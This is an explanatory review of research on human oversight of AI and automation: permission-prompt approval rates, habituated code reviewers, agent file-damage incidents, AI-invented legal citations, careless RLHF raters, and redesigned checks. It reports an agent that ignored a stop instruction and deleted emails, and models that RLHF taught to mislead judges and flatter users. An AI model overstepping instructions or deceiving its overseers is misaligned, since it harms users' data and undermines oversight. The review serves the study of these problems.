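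Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) ran a similar simulation in which the other instruments were always accurate. When the automated aid failed to flag an event, people using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people without the aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, people followed it about 65% of the time.

Radiologists have shown the same tendency with AI advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 of them to classify mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Expertise helped, as it did with silent defects, but the accuracy of the most experienced still fell from 82% with correct suggestions to 46% with wrong ones.

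Both the recent experiments and this older work show that reliable automation makes people less watchful and that expertise only partly protects against this. The short-lived effect of a visible failure also fits the 1993 result, because in both cases people paid more attention when they had a recent reason to doubt the machine.

The main difference between Skitka's cockpit experiment and code review is whether the evidence is already available. In the cockpit, people could see the right answer by checking the other instruments, so the remedy was to get them to look. A programmer checking an agent's code often has to create the evidence, for example by thinking of a refund that cancels a charge and then running that case. Most participants in the Dissanayake experiment looked beyond the required tests but still left most of the silent defects in place.

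## What logs, code-review histories and incident reports show

Usage logs and incident reports show what people do when no one is testing them, but rarely whether what they approved was bad. Researchers who plant errors know which approvals were mistakes, but nobody keeps a record of this in ordinary work.

### Approval rates and standing permissions

The 97% approval rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Code's permission prompts is, on its own, a poor measure of how careful users are. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. An overseer who refuses all the dangerous commands and no others approves 99.9% of prompts, compared with 100% for one who approves everything without looking. Real users refuse 3%, so under this assumption at most one refusal in 30 can involve a dangerous command. In the other refusals, the user presumably wanted something done differently.

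These users rejected 39% of plans, so they don't approve everything Claude shows them. The contrast with commands is good evidence that people read plans, but it doesn't show that they should refuse more commands. A plan covers a whole task, so it gives a developer much more to disagree with than a single command does, and rejecting it may just be a way of asking for changes. The stronger evidence that people don't read commands comes from the experiment in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous ones.

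Settings are more revealing, because a user who writes a standing rule has chosen not to be asked. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent of users allowed any command, and another 43% had blanket rules for Python or Node.js, so almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. The share of users with rules was growing by about a percentage point a week. Sixty-two per cent had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

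Some of these choices are sensible. "Don't ask again" may cover only a harmless command that runs the project's tests, and a developer may bypass the prompts on a disposable machine. Others may come from ignorance, since a person who allows Python may not realise that a Python program can delete files. Anthropic's figures don't separate these cases from carelessness.

The 97% counts only prompts that appeared. Sessions in bypass mode produce no prompts, and standing rules remove prompts for the commands that people approve most readily. The remaining prompts probably go to more careful users and concern less routine commands, so the figure likely understates how much runs without anyone examining it.

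Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026, but only in sessions that its safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. In 6.3% of those with manual approval, a grading model found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. The rate in ordinary sessions is presumably far lower. Anthropic didn't report whether users had approved these actions at a prompt or a standing rule had let them through.

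### Reviewers who approve more over time

Code review leaves a better record because researchers can follow the same person's decisions for months. On GitHub, a site where programmers share and develop code, a contributor proposes a change by opening a pull request. A reviewer can approve it, request changes or comment, and can attach comments to particular lines.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests that AI coding agents submitted to public projects between January and July 2025. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, 11,429 reviews in total, and divided the reviews into tenths by the reviewer's experience at the time.

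| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of inline comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The table compares the two extremes. The approval rate rose less between the first and second halves of each reviewer's history, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest didn't change.

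Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code is usually good, in which case approving more of it is reasonable. They may have been overloaded and eventually cleared a growing backlog by approving the code in it. Or they may have become habituated and stopped looking closely.

The workload explanation has some support. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. That is probably time spent in a queue rather than reading, although the data can't distinguish the two. But slower reviews were not significantly more likely to end in approval.

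Yu and colleagues favour habituation, combined with a growing workload, as the explanation for rising approval rates, mainly because of changes in how often reviewers commented. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate stayed steady wrote about as many as before. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had only come to trust the agents would still inspect the code as thoroughly. The drop in comments is weaker evidence than it seems, because reviewers usually write inline comments to point out problems or ask questions, and better code gives them fewer reasons to do either. If the agents improved, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if reviewers were perfectly attentive.

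Reviewers did not become more lenient in general, because their approval rate rose only for AI-written code. In January 2025 they approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of those by people in the same projects. By June the rate for human code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents. This is consistent with reviewers becoming habituated to agents, but also with agents improving, as all four of the main ones received updates that year.

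Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of experience and calendar date on each reviewer's approvals. More experience went with more approvals for 65% of reviewers, while a later date did so for only 46%, so improvements in the agents don't look like the main cause. But the two effects are hard to tell apart, because a reviewer's experience grows with time and the typical reviewer did only 17 reviews. The pull requests didn't get smaller, but they may still have become easier to approve, for example if teams learned which tasks to give an agent.

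The study does not measure whether the approved code was good. Measuring that would require tracing which approved changes later caused bugs or had to be reversed. Experienced reviewers' rising approval rate would be a failure of oversight if they let through a growing share of faulty changes, but a sensible saving of effort if that share stayed level or fell.

### Fewer comments, but not vaguer ones

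If reviewers were losing interest, their comments might become vague and repetitive. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang) tested this in September 2026 on 10,104 inline comments. It found the rise in approvals again, but this isn't independent confirmation because it used the same 400 reviewers and the same reviews.

They measured the variety of the vocabulary, how predictable the words were, how often comments referred to specific code, and whether comments asked for action. None of the four declined significantly with experience. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last.

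Reviewers therefore wrote fewer comments, but the ones they wrote were as specific as before. This suggests that their attention did not decline gradually across every review. It doesn't rule out that they read some pull requests properly and approved others at a glance, because a reflexive approval leaves no comment to analyse.

A more sensitive method did find that reviewers' later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance would explain. It used a language model to turn each comment into numbers representing its meaning. But each reviewer's comments drifted in a different direction, and a move to another part of the project could have the same effect. Changes in approval also tended to come before changes in how specific the comments were, so a manager who relied on the wording for a warning would probably get it late.

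### Reports of damaged files

People write incident reports after something has gone wrong, so these record harm that approval logs leave out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from bug reports on GitHub. In 158 of them, an agent had done confirmed harm. The others described attacks that researchers had demonstrated, or flaws that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

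Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had turned on a mode that approves everything automatically, often called "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval prompts were uninformative, and a few reports had both problems. In one example, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to replace one word in a file. Codex asked for permission to run a dense shell script and offered to stop asking about part of it in future.

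Most of the reported incidents had several causes. The model contributed to 168, for instance by deleting files it was supposed to rename, and the software that carries out the model's commands contributed to 218. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved data or secrets that the user couldn't recover.

The reports can't show that automatic approval caused more than a quarter of these accidents, even though it was on in 80 of the 290 (28%). If about a quarter of all sessions ran without prompts, as in Claude Code in mid-2026, the share would be close to that even if turning the prompts off made no difference. The comparison is crude, since the reports cover 13 products over two years, but it shows why accident counts are hard to interpret without a count of the sessions that went well.

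The sample is also skewed in ways that partly hide carelessness. People post bug reports to get the tool fixed, so those who clicked "yes" without reading have little reason to mention it, and the study has no category for them. People post about dramatic losses but not small ones, and a user who never notices that an agent leaked a password can't report it. Security researchers found most of the leaks that the affected users had missed.

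### The agent that didn't wait for approval

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described losing real email to OpenClaw, an autonomous AI agent. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox. When she connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails. She told it to stop from her phone, but it continued, and she had to run to the computer hosting it.

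Yue thinks the size of the inbox caused the problem, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. When a conversation gets too long for the model, the agent software shortens the earlier part, a process called compaction. The instruction to wait may have been lost in that process. This is Yue's own explanation, not the result of an investigation, but it is plausible. The file-damage study found 28 reports in which instructions had dropped out of the agent's memory, and 38 in which the agent still had them but did not follow them.

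The agent never requested Yue's approval, so she didn't approve anything carelessly. Her verification step was just an instruction in the conversation, and nothing would block a deletion if the agent lost that instruction. A more cautious person might have avoided her earlier mistake of treating the agent's good behaviour on a test inbox as evidence of how it would behave on a much larger and more important one.

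### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers who use AI to write a brief have to check that the cases it cites exist. This is far easier than finding a silent defect in code. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service that looks up a citation and shows the case if it exists. The lawyer still has to read the case carefully to confirm that it supports the argument.

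Many people skip even the easy part of verification. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is the main public database of court decisions about material that AI made up. It contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal data company. That is about three times the 712 that Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported in late December 2025. Growth may have slowed. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of new cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026.

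Most entries involve people representing themselves, who may not know that a chatbot can invent a court case or how to check whether a case exists. But by November, more than 800 involved licensed lawyers, who should know both.

Courts have held that the duty to check is the same whatever tool the lawyer uses. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, sanctioned a lawyer who had used AI to draft most or all of a brief, hadn't verified it and then wasn't forthcoming about what had happened. A lower court applied that ruling a month later in *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026), saying that a lawyer's duty "remains unchanged" with or without AI. The Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, based the obligation to verify citations on lawyers' duties of competence and candour in a similar ruling quoted by AEI, an American think tank.

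Having AI review a brief doesn't discharge a lawyer's duty to verify its citations. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in New York in which a lawyer put a brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases it cited didn't exist. After he filed more false citations, the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case. The court later ordered the lawyer to pay about $39,000 in fees and costs. The judge did not object to using AI for research and writing, but did object to filing the results unverified.

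The database counts the failures that a judge noticed and wrote about. It includes warnings as well as punishments, and some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Invented cases are the easiest AI errors to prove, so real cases cited for points they don't support are probably underrepresented. Nobody knows how many filings used AI and were accurate, so the total can't show how often lawyers fail to check or who is most careless. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributes 64% of a British collection to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers or their firms, but warns that these shares don't establish comparative error rates.

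### Does using agents erode the skill to oversee them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that careless approval comes partly from the work itself, because "oversight degrades the overseer." They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, even though the operator has to take over in the cases the machine can't handle. Someone who lets an agent write the code spends less time working through problems, knows the project less well and gradually loses the ability to judge what the agent produces. New programmers may never acquire that ability. Having to give so many routine approvals also wears down reviewers' attention.

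These records give much stronger evidence for the argument's claim that attention declines with use than for its claim that skill declines. Rising approvals, fewer comments and the spread of standing permissions are all what one would expect if attention declines. But if reviewers were losing the ability to spot faults, they should also have missed more of them in human-written code and approved more of it, and their approval rate for that code fell. Their comments on agents' code also stayed as technical as before, and the lawyers who filed invented cases still knew how to look up a case.

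This doesn't refute Mitchell and colleagues, because seven months may be too short for skills to fade, and the reviewers may have gone on writing most of their own code. Their position paper has no new measurements of overseers and relies on studies of other kinds of work and on programmers' own accounts of feeling distant from code they have to review. A direct test would have the same people review code without AI before and after a long period of using agents.

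They also answer the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a plan that is hard to follow. Agents are also changing faster than people can adjust. The code-review data are consistent with both views. A reviewer who approves more after 50 good pull requests may have learned how far to trust the agent or may have stopped checking, and we can't tell which without counting the bugs in the code they approved.

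## What careless raters teach a model in training

Some overseers are raters, who typically compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Companies use these judgements to train language models, so a careless judgement can affect how a model answers everyone, whereas a careless approval usually lets through one bad action.

### From ratings to behaviour

The standard method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer collects many comparisons and uses them to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score r and learns to predict which answer raters will choose:

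P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two answers have equal scores, raters choose each half the time, and when the scores differ by 2.2, they choose the higher-scoring answer 90% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal outcome described by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(k × r), where r is the answer's score and k is the strength of the training, and rescales the results to add up to one.

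At no point does the reward model check whether an answer is true. It learns whatever predicts the raters' choices.

### Coin flips and shared shortcuts

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one correct but hesitant and the other wrong but confident. Careful raters choose the correct one 90% of the time, but half of the raters are careless. The careless ones might click at random or all pick the confident answer. The last column shows how often a model is correct after training with k = 5 if it began by giving each answer half the time.

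| Raters | Votes for the correct answer | Model correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| All careful | 90% | over 99.9% |
| Half flip a coin | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% | 99% |
| Half pick the confident answer | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 0% = 45% | 27% |

Raters who choose at random shrink the correct answer's lead, but they can't reverse it while some raters are still careful. The developer then needs more comparisons to detect the lead. If more than 44% of raters share a shortcut that favors the wrong answer, that answer wins most comparisons, and collecting more of them only increases the reward model's confidence in the wrong preference. Training then amplifies even a narrow 45–55 loss for the correct answer into a large one.

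When the confident answer is correct, the same shortcut raises its share of the votes to 95%. The model therefore learns to sound confident whether or not it is right.

Experiments with real training runs support the view that random errors do limited harm unless they are very common. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that when fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered performance by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered performance by 20 to 30 points, though training still helped at 45%.

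Raters can make the same mistake without copying each other. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out that even independent errors don't average out if they are biased in the same direction, for example because all the raters work under the same stressful conditions. They haven't tested this on raters, but other researchers have found errors biased in one direction.

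### Confident answers with hidden errors

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models answer prompts in different styles, following instructions hidden from the raters. Paid raters marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

| Style | Answers with factual errors, according to raters | According to the researchers |
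|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which actually contained the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per style, so their error rates are rough, but the gap for assertive answers is too large to be due to chance.

These raters probably skipped the slow part of the job, looking up facts, even though the instructions told them to use Wikipedia or Google. They weren't clicking at random, since raters in another part of the study gave the lower score to an answer meant for a different prompt over 97% of the time. Raters also gave higher overall scores to more assertive answers, and to longer ones until the answers became repetitive.

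### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model trains on a flawed reward. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. They then asked people to judge answers from before and after training, without saying which was which. The 35 people judging answers about the passages had three minutes for each, and the 10 students judging programs had ten minutes for each.

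The rewards came from sources other than these hurried judges. For the passages, the researchers used either ratings from people with no time limit or votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they simulated hurried raters. In a pilot, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

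| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, untimed ratings | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were correct only slightly more often than before. When the untimed ratings were used as the reward, people misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than guessing.

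The change happened because the answers had become harder to judge, not because the judges were lazy. The trained models invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and some of their faulty programs passed every test that the judges wrote. The judges used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

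When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often, which is good evidence that the flawed rewards caused the problem. But the experiment is old, and its models had seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The result for programs also came from ten judges and only just reached statistical significance.

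### Shared biases in current ratings

Shapira and colleagues (2026) looked for one shared bias, favouring answers that agree with the user. They added a mistaken belief ("I think the answer is X") to factual questions, then generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large batches, agreement with the mistake rose on those prompts and fell on the rest.

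The scores can't show why agreeing responses scored higher. Raters may have found agreement kinder or shared the misconception, or the reward model may have lacked the relevant facts. The developer can subtract a penalty from the score when a response agrees with a false belief. This works however carelessly people rate, but it requires a reliable way to detect such agreement and corrects only a bias the developer already knows about.

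*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) found that raters often contradict themselves. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Raters who passed attention checks were also inconsistent, so inattention is not the only cause.

In a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the ratings more permissive. But part of the gap could arise because raters who score nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent. They also didn't test whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better model.

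### Raters who ask a chatbot

Some paid workers use a language model instead of their own judgement. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West gave Mechanical Turk workers a summary-writing task and estimated from keystrokes and writing style that 33–46% used a language model. Picking the better of two answers takes less effort than writing a summary, so fewer raters may bother to delegate it, but delegation is harder to catch because a click leaves no text to analyse.

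The temptation to copy a chatbot was already strong then. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) found that ChatGPT labelled tweets and news articles about 25 percentage points more accurately than crowd workers, for less than a third of a cent per label. A rater who copies a chatbot may therefore submit better labels than one who clicks at random. But if half the raters ask the same chatbot, its mistakes get half the votes, as the preference for confident answers did in the example.

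Projects treat raters' use of AI in different ways. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset whose creators required written reasons for 28% of ratings and removed more than 350 people for failing quality checks. Suspected use of AI to write responses was one ground for removal, though the total doesn't show how many people were removed for this reason. By contrast, the instructions for human labellers in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) explicitly covered the use of language models.

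### Critiques and easier answers

Developers can show raters a critique, in which another model lists an answer's problems. This may help a willing rater notice an error they would have missed. But Wen and colleagues observe that most studies of such aids didn't test them on subtle, misleading errors, where raters need the most help.

If a rater follows the critique without thinking, the critic effectively does the rating. Suppose the careless half of the raters in the example do this, and the critic is right on 80% of prompts. Across all prompts, correct answers get 85% of the votes, up from 70% when the careless raters flip coins. But on the prompts where the critic is wrong, correct answers again get only 45%, so training rewards the model for wrong answers that the critic favors.

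Raters may follow a wrong critique much as the radiologists followed wrong suggestions about mammograms. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people correcting labels filled in by AI had a weak tendency to leave errors in place, and that those who viewed AI more favourably left more errors. A critique that gives reasons could be easier to question than a bare label, or it could be more persuasive.

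Another approach is to train the model to write answers that are easy to check, for example by rewarding it when a weaker model can verify its steps. Training had the opposite effect in Wen's experiment. The faulty programs ended up with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the judges relied on tests instead of reading the code. Clearer answers make checking quicker and might persuade some careless raters to do it, but they don't help with a rater who still doesn't look. If that rater takes a tidy layout as a sign of correctness, the model will learn to produce tidy layouts. When raters check nothing at all, clearer answers help only if software does the checking.

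### Tests and proof checkers

For some tasks, developers can replace human raters with automatic checks, so that raters' carelessness can't affect the reward. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one, and a proof checker confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from the earlier ones.

The quality of the tests still matters. The programs in Wen's study became more misleading when the reward depended on two simple tests, while the full definition of correctness used an average of 34 per problem. People can also be careless when they write the tests or state the theorem, and a proof checker can't check whether the theorem is the one they wanted. Many things that raters judge, such as whether advice is tactful, have no test.

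### Estimating each rater's reliability

When human ratings are unavoidable, developers can estimate how far to trust each rater. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, add a reliability w to the earlier formula:

P(this rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−w(r_A − r_B))

A careful rater has a reliability, w, of 1, one who flips coins has 0, and one who deliberately gives wrong answers has −1. The method estimates the scores and every rater's reliability together, without needing questions with known answers. The researchers tested it on 250,249 judgements of which of two faces looked older. When they added simulated spammers until these made up 44% of the raters, the method performed far better than methods that trust everyone equally. Without the added spammers it barely helped, with 79.21% accuracy against 79.01%, perhaps because the dataset's creators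 had already removed poor raters.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to chatbot training by giving more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agreed. In one typical case, the model's win rate on a set of hard prompts rose from 43.7% to 46.6%.

Both methods estimate a rater's reliability largely from how well their choices match everyone else's, which can fail when raters are careless in the same way. In the example, two raters who always pick the confident answer agree every time. Two careful raters agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) if their mistakes are independent, and a careful rater agrees with a careless one only 10% of the time. In a large pool with equal numbers of each, a careless rater agrees with another rater chosen at random 55% of the time and a careful one 46%, so a method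 that relies on agreement would tend to score the careless raters as more reliable.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, suggest checking raters' consistency by showing them the same pair twice. They calculate that expert audits would need 100 to 500 samples per rater on three of their four datasets, because so many comparisons are close calls. But they model careless raters as choosing at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer gives the same verdict both times and passes the check. To catch that rater, a developer needs some comparisons whose right answers are known from another source, including some where the longer or more confident answer is wrong.

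## Experiments that redesigned the checking step

Designers can change what a check requires of careless overseers. Some redesigned checks stop the bad outcome even if the overseer pays no attention. Others only make it easier to pay attention, and their results have been weaker.

### Copying a code instead of comparing two

An attacker can intercept the connection when two devices pair wirelessly for the first time, as with Ana and Ben's messages. Each device computes a short code from the key exchange, and the codes almost always differ if someone has interfered. The pairing protocols don't let an attacker search for a match in advance, so the code can be much shorter than a key fingerprint. With a 15-bit code, the attacker's chance of success is about 1 in 33,000.

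In *Usability Analysis of Secure Pairing Methods*, Uzun, Karvonen and Asokan (2007) studied several ways to check whether two devices have the same code. In one, both devices show a code and the user says whether the codes match. In another, one device shows its code and the user types it into the other device, which compares the two.

Suppose an attacker has intercepted the connection between Ana's laptop, whose code is 4821, and her phone, whose code is 7350.

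| What Ana does | If she has to compare the codes | If she has to copy the laptop's code |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the instructions | Sees the mismatch and refuses | Types 4821, and the phone rejects it |
| Taps through without looking | Says they match, and the attacker is in | Types nothing, and the devices stay unconnected |
| Makes something up | Has a 50% chance of letting the attacker in | Has a 1 in 10,000 chance of typing 7350 |

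*Secure Pairing of "Interface-Constrained" Devices Resistant against Rushing User Behavior* (Saxena and Uddin, 2009) describes a "rushing user" who wants to transfer some photos and sees pairing as an obstacle. If the user makes the final decision, the quickest way to finish pairing is to say yes. If the phone makes it, the quickest way is to copy the code correctly. This follows from how the methods work, so it holds however careless users are.

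The phone must not display its own code, or Ana could type that one in. The code also has to be hard to guess. In one method from Uzun's study, the user picks the matching code from a list. Saxena and Uddin count this method as resistant to rushing because the device checks the choice, but a user who picks at random from three codes would let an attacker in a third of the time.

Copying is harder when a device has no screen or keypad. For Wi-Fi access points, Saxena and Uddin used a light that shows one of four colours at a time, and the user selects the same colours on the laptop. Each colour carries two bits, so a 15-bit code takes eight colours. The laptop compares the result with its own code, but the user still has to confirm the outcome on the access point. A rushing user could confirm a failed match, but the laptop would still refuse the connection.

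### Typing a number to approve a login

Many workplaces send a request to an employee's phone to approve each login after the password is entered. An attacker with a stolen password can trigger the same request. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (CISA, 2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency, describes attackers who send hundreds of requests until the employee approves one by accident or to make them stop. *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) reports Microsoft's finding that about 1% of users accept a simple request on the first try, so an attacker with 1,000 stolen passwords would get into about ten accounts by sending one request to each.

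One improvement is to show a code on both the login page and the phone and ask the user to compare them. In *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*, Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025) had 65 people go through 24 logins each, some of which were attacks. They approved more than 95% of the genuine logins, but also about 49.5% of the attacks. Shortening the code from six characters to four made no significant difference, nor did showing the login page on a computer instead of the phone.

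The 49.5% error rate is far above Microsoft's 1%, probably because the participants were logging in and expected a request. They also had no real account to lose. This rate is most relevant to an attacker who logs in just after the victim, so that two requests arrive close together.

Number matching requires the user to copy a number from the login page into their phone instead of making the comparison. If an attacker triggered the request, the number is on the attacker's screen, so an employee who wants to approve it has nothing to copy. Microsoft's version used two digits in 2022, which gives a random guess about a 1 in 100 chance. If the ten careless employees all guessed, the attacker would get into 0.1 accounts on average instead of ten.

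According to Weinert, attacks of this kind disappeared in tests with live customers once the customers turned on number matching and a display of the login's location and app. This is a company's claim about its own product, given without figures, and it doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. But a large effect is plausible, because tapping "approve" alone no longer completes a login.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) cover people who log in to US government systems. The section on *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* no longer lets users log in by comparing codes and approving a match, because they may approve without comparing. Users must instead transfer a code of at least six digits, and they can't pick it from a list because they might guess.

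Number matching doesn't stop phishing. If Ana enters her password on a fake login page, the attacker can immediately use it on the real site and show her the number that appears there. Ana copies the number correctly and lets the attacker in. CISA therefore recommends number matching only as an interim measure for organisations that can't yet adopt phishing-resistant logins, such as passkeys.

The method also needs a right answer that software can compare with what the user types. A request to delete a file has no such answer. Making Ana type the file's name first would show she had seen the name and might slow her down, but the software still couldn't tell whether she should delete the file.

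### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

When only a person can judge, designers can make that person commit to an answer before seeing the machine's recommendation. This is one form of cognitive forcing, which means adding steps that interrupt a quick, automatic response. Designers hope that people who already have an opinion will weigh the recommendation against it.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in meals, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing the suggestion, while others had to wait for it or click to request it. Taken together, these "cognitive forcing" designs led people to follow fewer wrong suggestions than simply showing the suggestion with an explanation. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped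 most, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial with a less encouraging result. In it, 30 physicians and 18 final-year students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

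The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. Its actual accuracy was 90% in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and 0%. In the last block, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording than the audio, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

As the AI got worse, the physicians' final answers fell from 81% correct in the first block to 58% in the last. Answering before seeing the AI's answer made no difference overall. In the last block, the group that answered first got 52.1% right, while the group that saw the AI's answer first got 64.6%. Every AI answer in that block was wrong, so these scores are also the shares of bad advice each group rejected.

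The effect of answering first differed significantly between blocks. But the 12.5-point gap in the last block could be due to chance, because each group had only 24 people and individual scores varied widely. The trial is therefore better evidence that making people answer first didn't help than that it did harm.

In the last block, the physicians who answered first were about as accurate before seeing the AI's answer as they had been in the first block. They did worse after seeing it, which means some of them dropped a correct answer for a wrong one. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the system, perhaps because of the 96% figure. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had got worse, and when asked directly, 18 said they had noticed.

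The two studies differ in too many ways to say why their results conflict. Buçinca's main result combines three kinds of forcing, and choosing a food swap is a very different task from hearing a heart murmur. The system in the trial also declined to 0% accuracy within 40 cases, which few real systems do.

Carelessness was probably not the physicians' main problem, because they made their own assessments before deferring to the AI. A careless person can get past a forced first answer even more easily, by clicking anything and then agreeing with the AI. The first answers could still be useful if software recorded them. In the last block, more than half of the first answers contradicted the AI, so a hospital that counted disagreements might have spotted the malfunction even though most of the physicians didn't.

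### Making the check cheaper

If Herley is right that people skip checks that aren't worth the effort, they should check more often when checking takes less effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find the right exit from a maze with the help of a simulated AI that sometimes chose the wrong one.

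In difficult mazes, people followed fewer wrong answers from the AI when it also gave an explanation that was quick to check. The explanation added little in easy mazes, which people could solve themselves. Explanations that were harder to read helped less. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance. These results help explain why explanations so often fail to improve oversight. Checking a paragraph of reasons can take as long as solving the original problem, whereas people can see at a glance whether a line drawn through a maze crosses a wall.

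Hossain and colleagues applied a similar idea to permission prompts in their study of an agent that sends raw invoices to an auditor. Reviewers who saw the full log had to connect the steps themselves. Another version of the prompt contained the same facts but linked the relevant steps and stated the consequence, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Reviewers still had to decide whether the user's instructions allowed that.

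Reviewers approved 24.2% of unsafe requests with the consequence display and 32.5% with the log. With the consequence display, they also decided faster (a median of 33 seconds instead of 39) and approved almost as many harmless requests. But the groups were small, and after adjustment the plausible effect ranges from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the consequence display and 7 of 30 with the log.

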